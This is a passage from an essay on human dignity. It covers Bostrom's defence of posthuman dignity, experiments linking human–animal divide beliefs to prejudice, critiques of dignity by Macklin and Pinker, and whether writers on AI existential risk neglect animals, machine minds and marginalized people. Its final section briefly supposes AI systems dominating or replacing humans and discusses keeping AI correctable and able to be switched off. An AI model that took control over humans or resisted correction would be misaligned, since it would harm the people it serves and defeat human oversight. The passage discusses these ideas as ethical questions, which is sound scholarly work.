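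In "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity", Bostrom (2005) argues for a similarly inclusive concept of dignity, in response to bioconservatives such as Kass and Fukuyama, who oppose using technology to alter human nature. He distinguishes two of their fears, that becoming posthuman would itself be degrading and that posthumans would endanger ordinary people. He answers the first by pointing out that cancer and dementia are natural, so a trait is not good just because it is natural. He answers the second by arguing that laws already allow people of very unequal abilities to live together.

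Bostrom thinks his opponents apply a double standard. A prehistoric hunter-gatherer might regard people today as posthuman because they live so long and can do so much with their tools, yet nobody thinks people today have lost their dignity. He also observes that Western societies have extended full moral status to women, nonwhite people and men without property, and suggests they could extend it further, to posthumans and perhaps to some of the higher primates.

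This is a good reply to the claim that all enhancement destroys dignity. It does not show that every future change would be harmless, because earlier changes did not give a small group far greater mental powers than everyone else. Women and enslaved people also had to fight for moral status, and ordinary humans might be in a poor position to fight posthumans for it.

### Does belief in human superiority make people prejudiced?

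Kymlicka's claim about prejudice can be tested. The best-known evidence comes from Canada, where Costello and Hodson (2010), in *Exploring the roots of dehumanization*, studied attitudes toward immigrants. They measured dehumanization indirectly, by asking which emotions people attribute to immigrants and to Canadians. Most people think animals can feel fear or happiness but only humans feel emotions such as remorse or compassion. On this measure, someone who attributes less remorse and compassion to immigrants than to Canadians treats immigrants as slightly less human. Costello and Hodson also asked about personality traits that people regard as uniquely human.

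In their first study, students who saw a wider divide between humans and animals dehumanized immigrants more, and those who dehumanized immigrants more had worse attitudes toward them. In the second, participants read one of four editorials, which emphasized that animals are similar to humans, that humans are similar to animals, that animals are inferior, or that humans are superior. Only the editorial that likened animals to humans reduced dehumanization, and it did so even among highly prejudiced people. Its readers were also more likely to think of immigrants and Canadians as one group and to feel empathy for immigrants, and both responses were associated with less prejudice. Costello's master's thesis, *Re-huminization*, describes what appears to be the same experiment with a neutral text added for comparison, so it is not an independent replication.

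Likening humans to animals did not help, although it seems to express the same idea as likening animals to humans. *Determinants and Consequences of Dehumanization* (Costello, 2012) suggests that people find it easier to excuse bad behavior when they think of themselves as animals. *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern* (Bastian, Costello and colleagues, 2012) reports three further studies in which comparing animals to humans again widened moral concern, including concern for marginalized people in the third study. The reverse comparison, which a critic makes by telling the public that humans are "just another animal," did not appear to have these effects.

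Those studies share two researchers. *Uticaj opažene sličnosti ljudi i životinja na međugrupne odnose* (Budžak, 2025), a Serbian doctoral thesis, provides a more independent test. It includes a survey and two experiments in which some participants read about the similarity of humans and animals and others read a neutral text. *Prejudice Across Species Lines* (Jaeger, 2024) used a much larger European survey from 2008, in which respondents said whether they believed that "humans were meant to rule over nature" and which of fifteen groups they would not want as neighbors.

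| Study | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Budžak, survey | 255 | Perceived similarity to animals had no significant link with dehumanization or social distance |
| Budžak, first experiment | 214 | Reading about similarity reduced speciesism |
| Budžak, second experiment | 265 | It also reduced dehumanization and increased empathy for ethnic minorities, but did not change social distance |
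| Jaeger, survey | 56,759 in 46 countries | People who believed in human rule over nature were more prejudiced against other people |

Social distance is how close a relationship a person would accept with a member of another group, for example as a neighbor or relative. It is nearer to actual behavior than a rating of someone's emotions, so it matters that social distance did not change. Budžak's second experiment partly replicates the Canadian result, but her survey does not.

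The association Jaeger found remained after he accounted for factors such as religion, education and politics, but it does not show that beliefs about nature cause prejudice. Some people like hierarchies, a trait psychologists call social dominance orientation, and may rank animals below humans and immigrants below natives for the same reason. In studies that Jaeger reviews, Dhont and colleagues found that the link between prejudice against animals and prejudice against ethnic groups was no longer significant once they accounted for this trait, while Jackson found that some of the link remained.

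Costello (2012) also studied children aged six to ten and found that white children attributed fewer uniquely human characteristics to a Black child in a photograph than to a white one. Children who saw a wider gap between humans and animals were more prejudiced, even after Costello accounted for their parents' prejudice. A short exercise led children to see a narrower gap, which suggests that schools could change this belief, though that would not necessarily change how children treat one another.

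Measuring dehumanization by traits also has a problem. Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021) pointed out that researchers had mostly asked about attractive human traits, such as generosity. When Enock's team included unattractive ones, such as jealousy and corruption, participants attributed those more strongly to immigrants, criminals and political opponents than to their own group. Jealousy is as human as generosity, so the earlier scores may have measured dislike rather than dehumanization. Costello can reply that in some studies people denied other groups even unpleasant human emotions. Some researchers use a more direct measure, asking people to place groups on a row of silhouettes running from an apelike ancestor to a modern human.

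The philosopher Kate Manne doubts that dehumanization explains as much cruelty as people suppose. In *Down Girl* (2017), she argues that people often hurt others because they see them as human. A man who punishes his wife for disobeying him thinks she owes him something, as only a person could. Humiliating people makes sense only if they can feel humiliated. Nazi propagandists compared Jews to poisonous mushrooms and vermin, but they also called them criminals and traitors, which only humans can be. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith replies that perpetrators can see their victims as human and subhuman at the same time.

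A 1975 experiment gives Smith some support. The psychologist Albert Bandura and his colleagues found that participants gave stronger electric shocks to people described as "animalistic" and "rotten". But "rotten" is an ordinary insult, so the stronger shocks may have come from contempt rather than dehumanization. If Manne is right about even some cases, convincing people that their victims are human will not always be enough to stop them.

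The psychological experiments also did not test the belief that matters most to defenders of dignity, that all humans have equal worth. They tested whether people think humans are superior to animals. A person can believe both, as the Catholic Church does. To test dignity itself, researchers would need to add an editorial on the equal worth of every human being, which none of these experiments included, and see whether it increased or reduced prejudice.

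### Is dignity an empty word, or a cover for coercion?

Some critics would stop using the word "dignity" but keep human rights. In a 2003 editorial titled "Dignity is a useless concept", the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that in medical ethics the word means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. One of her examples is medical students practicing procedures on people who have just died, which opponents of the practice call a violation of dignity. Macklin replies that the dead have no autonomy to respect, and that the real concern is the wishes and feelings of the relatives.

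The psychologist Steven Pinker went further in "The Stupidity of Dignity" (2008), an attack on a volume of essays from President Bush's Council on Bioethics. He argued that ideas of dignity change with time and place, and that people readily trade dignity for other goods, as when they submit to a colonoscopy. He also thought the concept could be harmful, because rulers and religious authorities have used it to impose their tastes on others.

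In France, for example, a man with dwarfism named Manuel Wackenheim earned a living by letting nightclub customers throw him onto a mattress. In 1995 the country's highest administrative court upheld a ban on such events, ruling that they offended human dignity. Wackenheim complained to the United Nations that the ban had put him out of work and that dignity consisted in having a job, but he lost. Someone who equates dignity with free choice will think the court violated Wackenheim's. The court's defenders can answer that the spectacle degraded other people with dwarfism, who had not agreed to it.

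Courts have also used dignity to restrain governments. South Africa's Constitutional Court relied partly on it when it abolished the death penalty in 1995. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have used innocent passengers as mere objects to save others. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) opens with the equal dignity of all people. Its drafters disagreed about religion and philosophy, so a word that each could interpret differently helped them agree.

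Macklin could accept these judgments and say that respect for persons would have produced the same results. That is plausible for the airline passengers. But if respect for persons means respect for autonomy, it gives less protection to someone like Kittay's daughter, who could not make most decisions for herself. The United Nations convention on disability rights (2006) names respect for disabled people's "inherent dignity" among its purposes. "Dignity" is vague, and officials can abuse it, but Macklin's substitute would give less protection to people who need it most.

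### Do people who warn about AI overlook these harms?

The charge of neglect depends first on what writers on existential risk mean by "humanity". Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, observes that they rarely define it. Some use it more broadly than the charge implies. The philosopher Toby Ord says his definition should include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. Hilary Greaves sees no cause for concern in the mere fact that humans might evolve into another species.

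Sauchelli shows that whether it would be an existential catastrophe for machines to replace humans depends on what a person fundamentally is. Animalists hold that each of us is a living human organism, so they would consider humanity extinct if machines replaced every human, however admirable the machines were. Others hold that each of us is a mind, and some of them add that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On that view, sufficiently humanlike machines could be some of "us", and a future in which only they remained might not be an existential catastrophe. Violently replacing people would still be terrible, but the replacement need not be violent. Sauchelli also imagines machines that try to save humanity from an environmental disaster and fail.

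Defining humanity broadly enough to include machine minds thus makes warnings of human extinction less clear. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone now alive probably does not want a definition under which the AI systems that killed them could count as surviving humans. Writers can avoid this problem by treating who might die and who matters morally as separate questions. Sauchelli, for example, doubts that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that makes people who they are, but allows that these systems might deserve moral concern, as animals do.

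When these questions are separated, the charge of neglect is weakest for machine minds. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that an AI might create and destroy vast numbers of conscious simulations, which he called "mind crime". Grabińska notes that the Transhumanist Declaration extends concern to animals and artificial intellects as well as humans. Anthropic began a research program on the welfare of AI models in 2025. The charge applies better to the dignity framing, since Leo XIV opposes rights for AI systems.

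People who warn of extinction face a conflict that few of their public statements mention. They want developers to be able to correct an AI system and switch it off, but doing so might harm the system if it were conscious. That harm would not make control wrong, since a society may also restrain a dangerous person, but it would fall on someone other than the humans being protected.

The record on animals is mixed. Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that humans are not the only beings who count, and that humans matter partly because they are the only beings known to respond to moral arguments. Singer is among the founding influences on effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy has funded work on farm animals as well as on AI. But most estimates of the harm of extinction count only human lives. Including animals could raise or lower these estimates, because people might one day end factory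 farming or spread it to other planets.

Neglect is easiest to show for people whom past definitions of the human excluded. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 papers on existential risk and found that almost none discussed ownership or politics. Chimakonam (2024), in *The ethics at the intersection of artificial intelligence and transhumanism*, objects that ethical guidelines for AI come largely from Europe and North America and mostly ignore African thought. She proposes principles based on an African view of personhood that emphasizes relationships between people. Although she criticizes Western bias, she shares the fear that AI will take control, and warns of "AI dominance", in which machines with superior moral abilities might treat humans as beings to manage rather than as equals.

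Ali's stronger suggestion, that warnings about AI serve to preserve white dominance, is also harder to accept when Chimakonam, an African philosopher, and the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal both issue such warnings. Ali can point out that the people who first developed the idea were mostly white Western men. Their background may well have affected what they noticed, but it does not show what they wanted the warnings to achieve.

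A short text can reasonably leave a subject out, as the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction did. The omission becomes serious when it affects a decision, as it could when developers decide whose values an AI system should follow. A company might prevent extinction by building a system that reliably obeys its owners, but anyone the owners regarded as less than fully human would be no safer than before.
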